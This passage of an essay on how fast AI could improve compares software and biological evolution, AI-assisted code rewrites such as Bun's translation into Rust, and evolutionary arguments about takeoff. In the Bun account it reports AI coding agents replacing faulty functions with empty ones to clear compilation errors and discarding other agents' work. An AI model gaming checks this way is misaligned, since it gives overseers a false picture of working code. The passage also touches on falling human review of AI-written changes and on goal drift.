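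The *E. coli* network had 1,378 genes and the kernel had 12,391 functions, according to *Biological Network Analysis*, a set of slides by the senior author, Mark Gerstein (2009). (Carl Zimmer's *Linux Versus E. coli* (2010) gives 1,378 as the number of interactions, but the percentages below fit only if it is the number of genes.) Yan's team sorted the genes and functions into three groups. Master regulators control others but are not controlled by anything in the network. Middle managers control some and are controlled by others. Workhorses control nothing. The team defined a module as a master regulator and everything below it.

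| | *E. coli* | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Master regulators | 4.6% | 29.6% |
| Middle managers | 5.1% | 58.2% |
| Workhorses | 90.2% | 12.3% |
| Number of modules | 64 | 3,665 |
| Average overlap between modules | 4.3% | 80.7% |
| Share of modules that use the most reused part | 15.6% | 87.5% |

The bacterium's network is a pyramid, with a few regulators above many specialised workhorse genes. In Linux, many functions rely on a small set of general-purpose ones, such as *printk*, which other functions call to record a message. An error in a function like *printk* can affect most of the kernel, whereas a fault in a typical workhorse gene affects few modules.

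Yan and colleagues compared how fast the old parts of each system change, using genes that many bacterial species share and functions that survive from one Linux release to the next. They placed both on a scale from *purifying selection*, in which nearly all changes disappear, to *adaptive evolution*, in which changes accumulate. The old genes had changed slowly, but many of the old functions, including heavily reused ones, had changed quickly. The team concludes that mutation and selection tightly constrain the hubs of the bacterial network, while programmers continually adjust the hubs of Linux.

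The most reused functions in Linux are not the ones that have changed least. This is the best direct evidence for step 2, because it shows that dependence on a part is not enough to keep it from changing. Programmers can change a heavily reused function because they can edit it together with everything that calls it, test the result and release it only once it works.

However, a hub in *E. coli* is a gene that controls many others, while a hub in Linux is a function that many others call. According to Zimmer, the oldest and least changed genes in *E. coli* are workhorses, such as those that help to build DNA, and the regulators above them are newer and have changed more. A workhorse gene may have only one regulator, yet everything the cell does may depend on that gene's protein. A map of which genes switch others on does not show this dependence. The comparison is therefore a weak test of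 the idea that parts change less when more depends on them, but it does show that old, heavily used code can change quickly.

Frequent rewriting is also weak evidence of fast improvement. Gerstein points out that when modules overlap, changing one may require a compensating change in a function they share. Zimmer likewise says that general-purpose functions need constant adjustment because reuse makes software fragile. In Live Science's *Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows*, Gerstein says that living things, by contrast, have more redundancy and less reuse. Reuse saves programmers from writing the same code repeatedly, but they spend some of the saved effort keeping the shared code suitable for everyone who uses it. Some of the rapid change in Linux is therefore maintenance, which a count of edits cannot distinguish from progress.

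Programmers don't rewrite all old code. Gerstein's slides divide the long-lived Linux functions into two classes, one that changed a lot and one that changed as little as the conserved genes. In the kernel's networking code, the core functions have changed little while developers added new components around them. Little Leaps' *Does evolution conserve software code in a similar way to genes?*, an informal analysis in a personal newsletter, found that about 60% of the most conserved functions in the code it examined were general-purpose utilities, close to the share of "housekeeping" genes, which every cell uses, among the most conserved human genes. The sample is too narrow to overturn the Linux result, but it suggests that the result may not hold for other programs.

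The kernel has also grown since 2010. Shape of Code's *number of calls to from functions vs function length* (2026) counted 259,939 functions in January 2026. That is about 21 times the number in the earlier comparison, although the two counts may not have covered the same parts of the code. A function may be harder to rewrite in a system of 260,000 functions than in one of 12,000.

### How much faster software changes

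Shou and colleagues, who include several members of the same Yale group, measured the difference in speed. They counted the links that appeared or disappeared between two versions of a network, then divided by the number of possible links and by the time between versions. The rate for the Linux kernel, measured over two years, was 0.00017 per possible link per year. The rate for gene regulation, the fastest-changing biological network, was 0.00024 per possible link per *million* years. By these figures, Linux changes about 700,000 times faster.

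The ratio is much less certain than it looks. The biological figure comes from species that separated 800 million years ago, long enough for later changes to hide earlier ones. For yeast species that separated about 25 million years ago, the measured rate is nearly 100 times higher, which reduces the ratio to about 7,000. Network size also matters, because the number of possible links grows with the square of the number of parts. Shou's team estimates that its yeast networks are 20 to 100 times smaller than the complete ones, which could have inflated the biological rate by a factor of three to ten. By the same measure, the Linux kernel changes several times more slowly than a typical family tree, a result the team describes as contrary to popular opinion.

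The higher ratio would shrink Yudkowsky's five million years of hominid brain growth to about seven years, and the lower ratio would shrink it to about 700 years, so even the higher ratio would not guarantee a fast takeoff. These figures are not a forecast for AI, because human programmers made the changes to Linux and an AI could write code much faster. They are also based on all changes to a network, whether or not they improved anything.

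### Reuse without fragility

*Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) found that reuse need not make large software systems too fragile to change. Debian is an operating system built on the Linux kernel. It consists of separate *packages*, such as a web browser or a library for displaying images, and many packages need others to work. The study mapped these dependencies in all 14 stable releases up to June 2019 and compared them with the regulatory networks of yeast and four bacteria.

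The first release had 486 packages, and the number grew exponentially. At first, about 80% of packages had no others depending on them. That share fell in later releases as developers reused more of one another's work. The average number of other packages that each package needed rose from 1.5 to about 4.75, then levelled off.

To measure fragility, the researchers removed one package at random, along with every package that depended on it, directly or indirectly. They repeated this 10,000 times for each release. The average share of the system that failed fell over time, even though packages came to depend on one another more. This is probably because developers reused packages mainly within modules, which made failures less likely to spread from one module to another. From the eighth release onwards, Debian also divided more cleanly into modules, and it ended up about as modular as the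 gene networks.

Debian still has far more reuse than the gene networks, where over 85% of genes control no others. This matches what Yan's team found. But the study qualifies the choice Gerstein describes between robustness and economy, because Debian's developers improved both. For AI, this implies that the conservative constraint on ordinary code may weaken if developers organise the code well, and an AI able to do research could presumably organise it well too. The study does not show how quickly that could happen. Debian took more than two decades, and the researchers tracked which packages depended on which, not how fast the code inside each package changed. They found no single event that explained the turn around the eighth release, but they suggest that a new installation system and the arrival of Ubuntu, a popular operating system built on Debian, both contributed.

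In 2013 the biologists Tin Yau Pang and Sergei Maslov compared the genes that 500 bacterial species use in their metabolism with 200,000 Linux packages installed on more than two million computers. In both, the parts that the most other parts depended on were also the most common. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Researchers Find Surprising Similarities Between Genetic and Computer Codes* reports that in both systems the number of parts that everything else needs is about the square root of the total. If this relationship holds at larger sizes, the share of indispensable parts shrinks as a system grows, from about 100 in a system of 10,000 parts (1%) to about 1,000 in a system of a million (0.1%).

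An indispensable part can still change. A package that every computer needs may receive a new version each month, and Pang and Maslov measured only whether a package was present. The rule also applies only to systems that add parts independently from a common pool, as bacteria do when they pick up genes from one another and Linux users do when they install packages. Maslov does not expect it to hold for Windows, whose code is proprietary. The rule might describe the open-source packages that AI developers use, but a trained model is not made of parts that developers can install or remove one at a time.

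## What slows change in large programs

The popular game SimCity had a bug that made it sometimes read memory it had already released for other uses. This did no harm under DOS, the older operating system, but it would make the game crash under Windows 95. Microsoft couldn't correct the copies people already owned, so during development it added code to Windows that detected SimCity and managed memory more leniently while the game was running. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft programmer, told the story in *How Microsoft Lost the API War* (2004).

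Microsoft's programmers could edit any line of Windows, but some edits weren't worth making because they would break other people's programs. Large programs therefore have their own constraint on change, contrary to the simplest reading of step 2. Whether this constraint would slow down an AI depends on how much of it comes from the software and how much from the limits of human programmers.

### How a program comes to resist change

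Dependencies make software more work to change, but they seldom make changes impossible. If 100 parts of a program use the same function, and an edit to that function has an independent 1% chance of breaking each of them, the chance that nothing breaks is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A mutation that breaks something vital usually dies with its carrier, but a programmer can find out what broke and repair it, which in this example would mean one repair on average.

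Repairs of this kind require access to the parts that broke. Linux kernel developers can access the kernel's own functions, but not the many programs that run on it. They are therefore much stricter about the kernel's *interface*, the set of commands through which programs use it, and have a firm rule against changes that would break those programs.

Users also come to rely on behaviour that a system's documentation doesn't promise. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, states that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of a system. Even making a function faster can break a program that relied on the delay. Such dependencies are hard to find in advance because they aren't shown in manuals or in maps of which functions call which.

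Programmers usually guard against breaking software with automated tests, small programs that run parts of the software and check the results. Many projects reject any change that fails a test. Tests take time to run, and programmers have to rewrite some of them whenever they change the software's behaviour on purpose. But without tests, a programmer who changes old code may not learn what broke until users complain, so leaving it alone is often safest.

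### Lehman's laws

The computer scientist Meir Lehman thought that large programs had a natural pace of change, which managers could do little to alter. In the 1970s he and Laszlo Belady studied OS/360, an IBM operating system with more than 20 releases. By 1996 Lehman had proposed eight laws for programs that people use in the real world. According to the best-known laws, such a program must keep changing or become less useful, and it grows more complex unless someone works to simplify it.

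Two of the laws are about speed. The fourth, *conservation of organisational stability*, holds that the average rate of effective work on a program stays roughly constant throughout its life, even if the staff and budget grow. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, gave one reason in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Ten programmers form 45 pairs who may need to coordinate, while 100 form 4,950, so a larger team spends more of its time communicating.

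Under the fifth law, *conservation of familiarity*, the average amount of change per release also stays roughly constant. Developers and users have to understand each release before they can deal with the next, and a very large release leaves them with too much to relearn. In OS/360, unusually large releases tended to cause problems that IBM needed another release to fix.

Lehman's group later found that growth per release often declined. His collaborator Władysław Turski proposed a simple model in 1996. If each release receives the same effort *E*, and the cost of adding a module rises with the square of the program's size *S*, then

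*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ + *E*/*S*ₙ².

Over many releases, this makes a program's size grow as the cube root of the number of releases. A program that reached a certain size after 10 releases would reach twice that size after about 80. If software in general behaved like this, an AI that built on its own code would slow down sharply as the code grew.

Open-source programs often don't behave like this. Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu, in *Evolution in Open Source Software* (2000), found that the Linux kernel had passed two million lines and was growing at an increasing rate. More than half the code consisted of drivers, which operate particular devices. Drivers depend very little on one another, so a programmer can add one without understanding the rest. The number of contributors had also grown, but according to the fourth law that should have made little difference.

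Later tests gave mixed results. Guowu Xie and colleagues (2009) examined 653 releases of seven open-source programs and confirmed that programs keep changing, growing and becoming more complex. Their data did not support a constant work rate or a constant amount of change per release. Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson (2010) studied 810 versions of Linux and got more favourable results. They found support for several laws, mainly those about growth and the steadiness of the development process, but showed that the results depend on how one measures change.

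The two laws about speed are therefore a poor basis for predicting how fast software can change. They describe some organisations well, but they mostly reflect the time people need to coordinate and to understand unfamiliar code. AI systems may also need to do both, but Lehman's data don't show how long they would take.

### Ageing and replacement

In *Software Aging* (1994), the computer scientist David Parnas described two ways in which programs age. One is that the world changes and the program doesn't. The other is what he called "ignorant surgery", in which people who don't understand the original design make changes that are inconsistent with it. After many such changes, nobody fully understands the program, and each new change takes longer and is more likely to introduce errors.

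Hanson extends this argument to complex systems in general. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he observes that large software systems become harder to change usefully as their makers adapt them to new conditions, until starting again takes less work than continuing. He expects software copies of human brains to become less flexible with experience for similar reasons, so younger copies would eventually replace them. Similarly, organisms' bodies wear out, and their offspring start again from a single cell.

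If Hanson is right, an AI would have to rebuild its software from time to time rather than keep editing it forever. How fast it improved in the long run would depend on how much work each rebuild took.

Human programmers have lost a lot of time and knowledge by rewriting large programs. Spolsky's essay *Things You Should Never Do* (2000) criticised Netscape for rewriting its web browser from scratch, which left it about three years without a major new version. He argued that the strange-looking lines in old code are often fixes for bugs that took someone weeks to find, and that a rewrite throws that knowledge away.

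Rewrites also take longer than planned because the old program keeps changing. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical case, in which a team expects to need nine months but then finds that about six more remain because the original has gained new features. If the old program grew at 40% of the speed at which the team could copy it, the rewrite would take 9/(1 − 0.4), or 15 months. If the team could copy code 25 times faster and the old program grew at the same rate as before, that growth would be only 1.6% of the copying speed. The rewrite would take 11 days, of which the new features would account for only a few hours.

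### Two rewrites in 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, which Rust prevents or handles automatically. The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it, with no time for other improvements, so he would never have attempted it by hand.

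With AI, the translation took 11 days. Sumner worked at Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and used an unreleased version of its model Claude. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude ran at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another fixed them. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

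The copies of Claude also had coordination problems. Soon after they started on the full set of files, some ran commands that temporarily removed or discarded the others' work. Later, when Sumner asked them to fix compilation errors, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. He solved both problems by changing the instructions, the second within a few hours, which is much faster than reorganising a team of people. An expert still had to notice what had gone wrong, and Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

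GitHub carried out a similar project on the *scaffold* of its Copilot coding agent, the ordinary program that gives a trained model tools, memory and instructions. The translation produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Stephen Toub writes that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). He estimated that it would have taken a whole team a year or two, whereas one developer did most of it in a few months (quoted in Downie, *Making the migration affordable*, 2026). News reports put the AI bill at $120,000 (cited in Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026).

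The Rust version of Bun, at roughly 780,000 lines, is about the same size as GitHub's program, but GitHub's project took nine times as long. This is probably partly because GitHub replaced its program piece by piece, while Sumner replaced all of Bun at once. GitHub's team split the work into 128 *pull requests* (proposed changes that developers review before adding them to the main code), reviewed them, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

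### Why translation is an easy case

A translator doesn't have to decide what the new program should do, because it should do what the old one does. Sumner also kept the structure of the original, so many copies of Claude could work on different files at the same time. Most importantly, his team had written Bun's tests in TypeScript, a third language, so the same tests could check both versions. The tests made over a million checks, and Sumner didn't merge the new code until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted.

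The tests still missed some differences. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line inside a safety check also did some necessary work. Zig ran the line in every version of the program, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so that version skipped the work.

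A translation can lose much more when the tests are less thorough. Wang and Sengupta (2026), in *From Translation to Superset*, used a language model to translate Codex CLI, another coding agent's scaffold, from 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python. They guided the work with public benchmarks, which measure how well an agent completes a set of tasks. A behaviour that none of those tasks uses could disappear without affecting the score.

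Many older systems have neither good tests nor anyone who remembers the design. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". He calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Sumner worked faster than Microsoft's goal, but on a well-tested program he had written himself. His success doesn't answer van Deursen's objection, which concerns the old systems of governments and banks.

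Translation also changes a lot of code for a modest immediate improvement. The new Bun was 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests and fixed 128 bugs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on Bun and started 10% faster on Linux after the switch, but Sumner reports that otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

The larger benefit may be that Bun became easier to improve. The old version lost about 3 megabytes of memory each time it performed a common operation. The team had written a fix in Zig but was not confident enough to adopt it, because programmers had to remember to release memory at each place that used it. Rust releases memory automatically, which made the fix safe enough to include. Memory use after 2,000 operations fell from 6,745 megabytes in the old version to 609 in the new one. A rewrite can therefore reverse some of the ageing that Parnas and Hanson describe, and AI has made rewrites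 much easier for programs with good tests.

### Writing speed and delivery speed

Most of Bun's new code existed after a single day. By Sumner's log, Claude added about 800,000 lines on 4 May, and at that point none of it worked. Getting it to work, and then getting it to users, took much longer:

| Stage | Days from the start |
|---|---|
| Claude has written most of the code | 1 |
| All tests pass and Sumner merges the code | 11 |
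| Claude Code begins to use it | 45 |
| Stable release for all users | 109 |

Checking accounts for only part of the last gap. *Bun 1.4* (2026), the announcement of the stable release, lists many new features that the team added in the meantime. The table still illustrates the difference between *writing speed*, how fast programmers or AI systems produce code, and *delivery speed*, how fast finished changes reach users. A takeoff would depend on delivery speed, because an AI gains nothing from an improvement to its software until it runs the improved version.

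Among developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI has raised writing speed much more than delivery speed. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub to compare developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap, because the first figure includes agents that work unsupervised. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, explains that the researchers calculated no effect of these agents on releases, since they cannot release software directly. Without these agents, the increase in commits was 140%.

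The gap is wider for lines of code. Agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of lines by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. If all the extra code ended up in releases, the average release would contain seven times as much new code, a large exception to Lehman's fifth law. Much of the extra code probably never reaches users. The study also found more new apps in major app stores, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months.

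Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that people still perform, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the standard formula is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

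If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code alone raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it to only 1.26. Doubling both raises it to 2. Even infinitely fast coding therefore brings a limited gain as long as people do some of the work.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found no such gap between written and merged changes at one software company, although human reviewers came under strain. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. Among the 802 developers studied, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by April 2026. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. Other changes, possibly including better AI models, produced the rest.

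The company now had three times as many pull requests but only one and a half times as many reviewers, so it gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers still merged 85% of pull requests into the main code, down from 91%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in human review in public repositories of AI research code as signs of automation increased.

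Developers at the company did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues caution that these measures can miss serious failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, which is the kind of damage Parnas had in mind. But the results suggest that the supply of human reviewers need not limit delivery speed for long. An AI past the threshold could write, review and release code itself, which would remove the human term from the formula, along with the ceiling of 1.26.

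The age of the code also mattered, which is the best evidence in either study for a limit in the software itself. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation. Development can be much easier with no old code. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who started from an empty repository and directed AI agents that built a product of about a million lines in five months. Bun's old code didn't prevent a fast translation, but adding features to an old program requires deciding what it should do next, which its tests can't determine.

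Some checking also has to wait for real use. One of the 19 faults in Bun cut the number of long file names it could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Every test passed, and the fault appeared only when users ran Bun on projects that exceeded the new limit. More reviewers might have spotted it, and an AI could run many more simulated projects than Sumner's team did. If neither would expose a fault, it stays hidden until users run into it, however quickly the AI could then fix it.

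## What human evolution implies about speed after a threshold

About 10,000 years separate the first farms from the Moon landings. That is roughly 400 generations, and at 1 bit per generation, natural selection could have added only 50 bytes to the human genome in that time, or about one line of text. Human abilities grew enormously anyway, because people passed on what they had learned. Yudkowsky and others treat this as a precedent for AI: a slow process produced something that then improved much faster by other means. The argument has four premises:

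1. Natural selection improved the brains of human ancestors steadily, with no sign that each gain was harder to find than the last.
2. The genetic changes that separate humans from chimpanzees are small compared with the difference in what the two species can do.
3. Once people could build on one another's knowledge, they progressed much faster than their genes changed, while the brain stayed nearly the same.
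4. An AI could improve its equivalent of the brain as well as its knowledge, so it would progress faster still.

### Returns on a better brain

The evidence for steady improvement comes from fossils. By the dates in Yudkowsky's 2013 report, about 3.2 million years separate the early hominid *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first.

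Yudkowsky acknowledges that three named fossils are a weak basis for a trend, so he adds an argument from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominid brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He infers that better brain design made extra brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

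Selection on the brain may also have become stronger as hominids came to compete more by their wits, so progress could have stayed steady even if each gain took more selection than the one before. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did intensify, but he argues that the value of each improvement can't have fallen very far, because brain evolution would then have nearly stopped. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has a 0.6% chance and takes 8,750.

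This calculation measures reproductive success, which is an imperfect guide to problem-solving. Someone slightly cleverer than a rival may win the mate they both want, but an AI that is slightly better at designing chips gets no such outsized reward. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could have inflated the returns to intelligence.

Luck could distort the record too, because only a species that evolved intelligence can look back and ask how hard it was. Yudkowsky illustrates this by imagining lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes ten hours or more on average. The few who succeed will have spent similar amounts of time on each lock, even if one is ten times harder than another. If human intelligence needed several very improbable steps, they should therefore be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. Hominid evolution took only a few million years,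 which is too short for one of these steps, so it was probably about as easy as it looks.

The fossil record, however, ends at the human level, roughly where a takeoff would begin. Yudkowsky extends the argument past that point by assuming that the difficulty doesn't suddenly rise there, and that engineers find improvements more easily than natural selection does because their unfinished designs don't have to survive. This is a good reason to expect engineers to face fewer obstacles, but we can't infer from it how long the remaining ones would take to overcome.

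### How small the genetic difference is

An estimate of the genetic difference starts with the number of generations. The biochemist Laurence Moran, in *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025), counts about 44 million differences between matching regions of the two genomes. That means about 22 million changes in each lineage since their common ancestor. Moran puts the mutation rate at about 100 per generation. Most mutations have no effect on survival, and these accumulate at the rate at which they arise, so dividing 22 million by 100 gives 220,000 generations. If the 100 mutations are a total for both copies of a newborn's genome, each copy gains only 50, and the answer is 440,000. Yudkowsky's own figure is "a few hundred thousand". At 300,000, the disputed rates of selection give very different totals:

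| Bits per generation | Total over 300,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 1 (Yudkowsky's estimate for mammals) | 37.5 kilobytes |
| 600 (Hledík and colleagues' upper figure for a species like humans) | 22,500 kilobytes |
| 5,000 (average in MacKay's example) | 187,500 kilobytes |

If selection added 1 bit per generation, everything it added to the human lineage would fit into 37.5 kilobytes, or about 1,000 lines of code. The old version of Bun had more than 535,000 lines. Only some of those 37.5 kilobytes could have gone to the brain, because selection also changed the legs, hands, skin and immune system. If so little information was enough to get from ape to human intelligence, an AI at the human level might be only a few pages of code away from one far above it.

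At MacKay's rate, the total is 15 times what the genome in his example can hold, so selection would have had time to rewrite that whole genome. The speed of selection would then place no useful limit on how much human brains could differ from chimpanzee brains.

The genomes are better evidence than either rate. In MacKay's example, about 2,500 sites per generation change to the better version. The human lineage has accumulated at most about 100 changes of any kind per generation, and most of them had no effect, so selection cannot have sustained the rate in MacKay's example. Suppose that one in 100 of the 22 million changes mattered. Recording the position and new base for each of those 220,000 changes would take about 34 bits, or roughly 900 kilobytes in all. This is 25 times the low estimate, and it leaves out stretches of DNA that only one species has. It is still small compared with many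 ordinary programs, so the premise that a small design change can matter a great deal still holds, though the change may be as large as a megabyte.

But a change that takes little space to write down can be very hard to find. A random 40-bit password takes up only five bytes, yet guessing it could take a trillion attempts. Natural selection needed hundreds of thousands of generations, each with many thousands of individuals, to find the changes in the human lineage. Those changes worked only because they modified a brain that had already been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. In terms of the earlier formula for the rate of improvement, the chimpanzee comparison suggests that the gain from a helpful change can be very large, but it doesn't show what share of an AI's attempts would help.

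### Knowledge outside the genome

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) estimates the size of this loss. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. The figure is very rough because it treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one round of selection, but the gap is so large that culture would still be faster even if the estimate were considerably wrong.

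Culture therefore let humans escape the genetic limit on how fast a species can gain useful information. Human genes kept changing too, and Yudkowsky mentions a claim that this change has sped up as much as a hundredfold since farming began, although he suspects much of it concerned traits such as digesting milk. But nobody could deliberately redesign the brain.

Yudkowsky infers that an AI would grow faster than human civilisation because it could redesign its own equivalent of the brain. Hominid brains improved steadily under fairly constant pressure from natural selection, while in a self-improving AI the pressure towards improvement would increase with each gain. The length of each round of improvement would still determine whether the growth took days or decades.

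Yudkowsky himself raises the difficulty that culture may have been a one-time gain. The Moon landing depended on a large population and writing as well as better brains, so better brains alone achieve less than that example suggests. An AI trained on human writing starts with accumulated knowledge, so it can't gain that advantage a second time.

He replies first that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between their brains, they would probably never understand linear algebra, so better brains must have mattered as well. His second reply is that humans may have gained only a small part of what sharing knowledge can offer. A physicist needs years to teach a student, who still never learns everything the physicist knows, whereas developers can copy a trained model together with all its skills. This is a strong argument that existing skills could spread quickly, but a weaker one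 that the copies would quickly discover something new.

### Whether one system would pull away

Humans outpaced chimpanzees partly because useful genes almost never pass between the two species. Hanson pointed out in the 2008 debate that human inventions do spread, through imitation and communication, which limits how far any one inventor can get ahead. He asked what would stop one AI's improvements from reaching the others, questioning the assumption behind the evolutionary precedent that a single AI would outgrow its rivals as a single species did.

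Yudkowsky agrees that knowledge leaks explain why no country has pulled far ahead. When he wrote, China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could import knowledge other countries already had. But he thinks AI projects might leak much less than countries. Developers could keep their methods secret, and their systems might differ so much that an improvement to one would be useless to another. If growth were steep enough, a lead of seven days could become decisive. He also describes the opposite case, in which AI systems are similar enough to trade improvements freely and most of each system's progress comes from the others.

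The disagreement matters a great deal for who would control advanced AI, but less for how fast it would arrive. Hanson himself has predicted that the world economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year. Leaks might even speed up overall progress, since each developer could build on the others' discoveries.

### What natural selection favoured

The AI researcher Paul Christiano challenges the chimpanzee comparison more directly. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes at length, points out that selection favoured chimpanzees for skills that helped each animal survive and breed, never for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. When selection began to favour different skills in human ancestors, technological ability rose sharply, largely as a by-product.

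Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly, because developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. He thinks sudden jumps, though common in features that nobody is trying to improve, are rare in those that everybody is trying to improve. He therefore rejects the step from the second premise to AI, since the chimpanzee–human gap, even if real, arose while evolution was selecting for something other than usefulness.

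Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's forecast. He expects the world economy to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Ngo notes that this is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

Yudkowsky replied in a running commentary on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He concedes that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim for general ability, but argues that evolution added relatively few genes to an ape and produced a species that could master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. He thinks this shows something about which designs are possible, whatever selection happened to favour. As he puts it, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability". He adds that a difference between evolution and AI development is not by itself evidence that AI will progress smoothly.

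Ngo tries to work out which of them is right by asking why other animals have so little culture. If evolution was not selecting for culture, Christiano's explanation works. If culture is of little use until a species has nearly human abilities in other respects, there would have been a jump even under direct selection for culture. Such a jump could come from more accurate copying. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average. At 95% it lasts for about 20, and at 99% for about 100. A small improvement in learning can therefore greatly increase what a group knows.

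Ngo gives a 45% chance that the main explanation is a lack of selection for culture, 40% that culture is not very useful to less able species, and 15% that cultural skills are too complex for them to acquire. He also doubts that developers will notice every simple improvement, since AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook an idea for a long time, it could have a larger effect when they try it, because they would have much more computing power by then.

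A commenter on Ngo's essay objects that what developers select for matters more than how skilfully they search. On this view, even developers as undiscerning as natural selection would make fairly smooth progress if they always kept the more useful system. Ngo responds with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. He leans slightly towards thinking that the monkeys would reach it about as abruptly as humans did. Nobody has run a comparable experiment, so the percentages he gives are best read as an expression of his uncertainty.

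The share of Anthropic's research that AI does largely unsupervised rose from 1% to 26% in five months, which fits part of each view. AI was useful while its ability was still partial, as Christiano predicted, whereas chimpanzees have never done even 1% of the work of building a spacecraft. But the rise was fast, so even smooth progress can leave people little time to respond.

### A jump without self-improvement

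Nate Soares draws a different lesson from human evolution in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI begins to work well in fields far beyond those it trained on. He mainly worries that the AI's goals would not stay as its developers intended, but his prediction about ability also bears on takeoff. He notes that humans, using machines, broke sharply with previous trends in how fast and high animals could fly and how much they could carry. Humans didn't need many generations of selection for rocket engineering, because abilities that had evolved for other purposes were general enough.

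Soares says he isn't talking about recursive self-improvement. Humans don't understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them, yet they easily outperform other animals. So his argument doesn't need the fourth premise, which requires an AI to improve its own equivalent of the brain. If he is right, a rate limit on such improvements might not prevent a large jump, because an AI could become far more capable by applying general abilities it already had.

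Human history is a poor guide to how quickly AI would advance after crossing a threshold of general ability. People with brains much like ours lived for more than 100,000 years before anyone built an aircraft. General ability may have been necessary, but people also had to accumulate a great deal of knowledge first.

### Whether AI faces the same bottleneck

Pope attributes the human jump to the removal of one bottleneck. Learning within a lifetime was always much more powerful than selection, but until culture arose, nearly everything an individual learned was lost when it died. He argues that brains improved smoothly, and that culture then suddenly allowed this learning to accumulate. An AI that outpaced culture by the same factor of 100,000 by which culture outpaced genes would fit 10,000 years of progress into about five weeks. A takeoff that fast would require a similarly vast untapped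 resource, and Pope thinks AI development has none.

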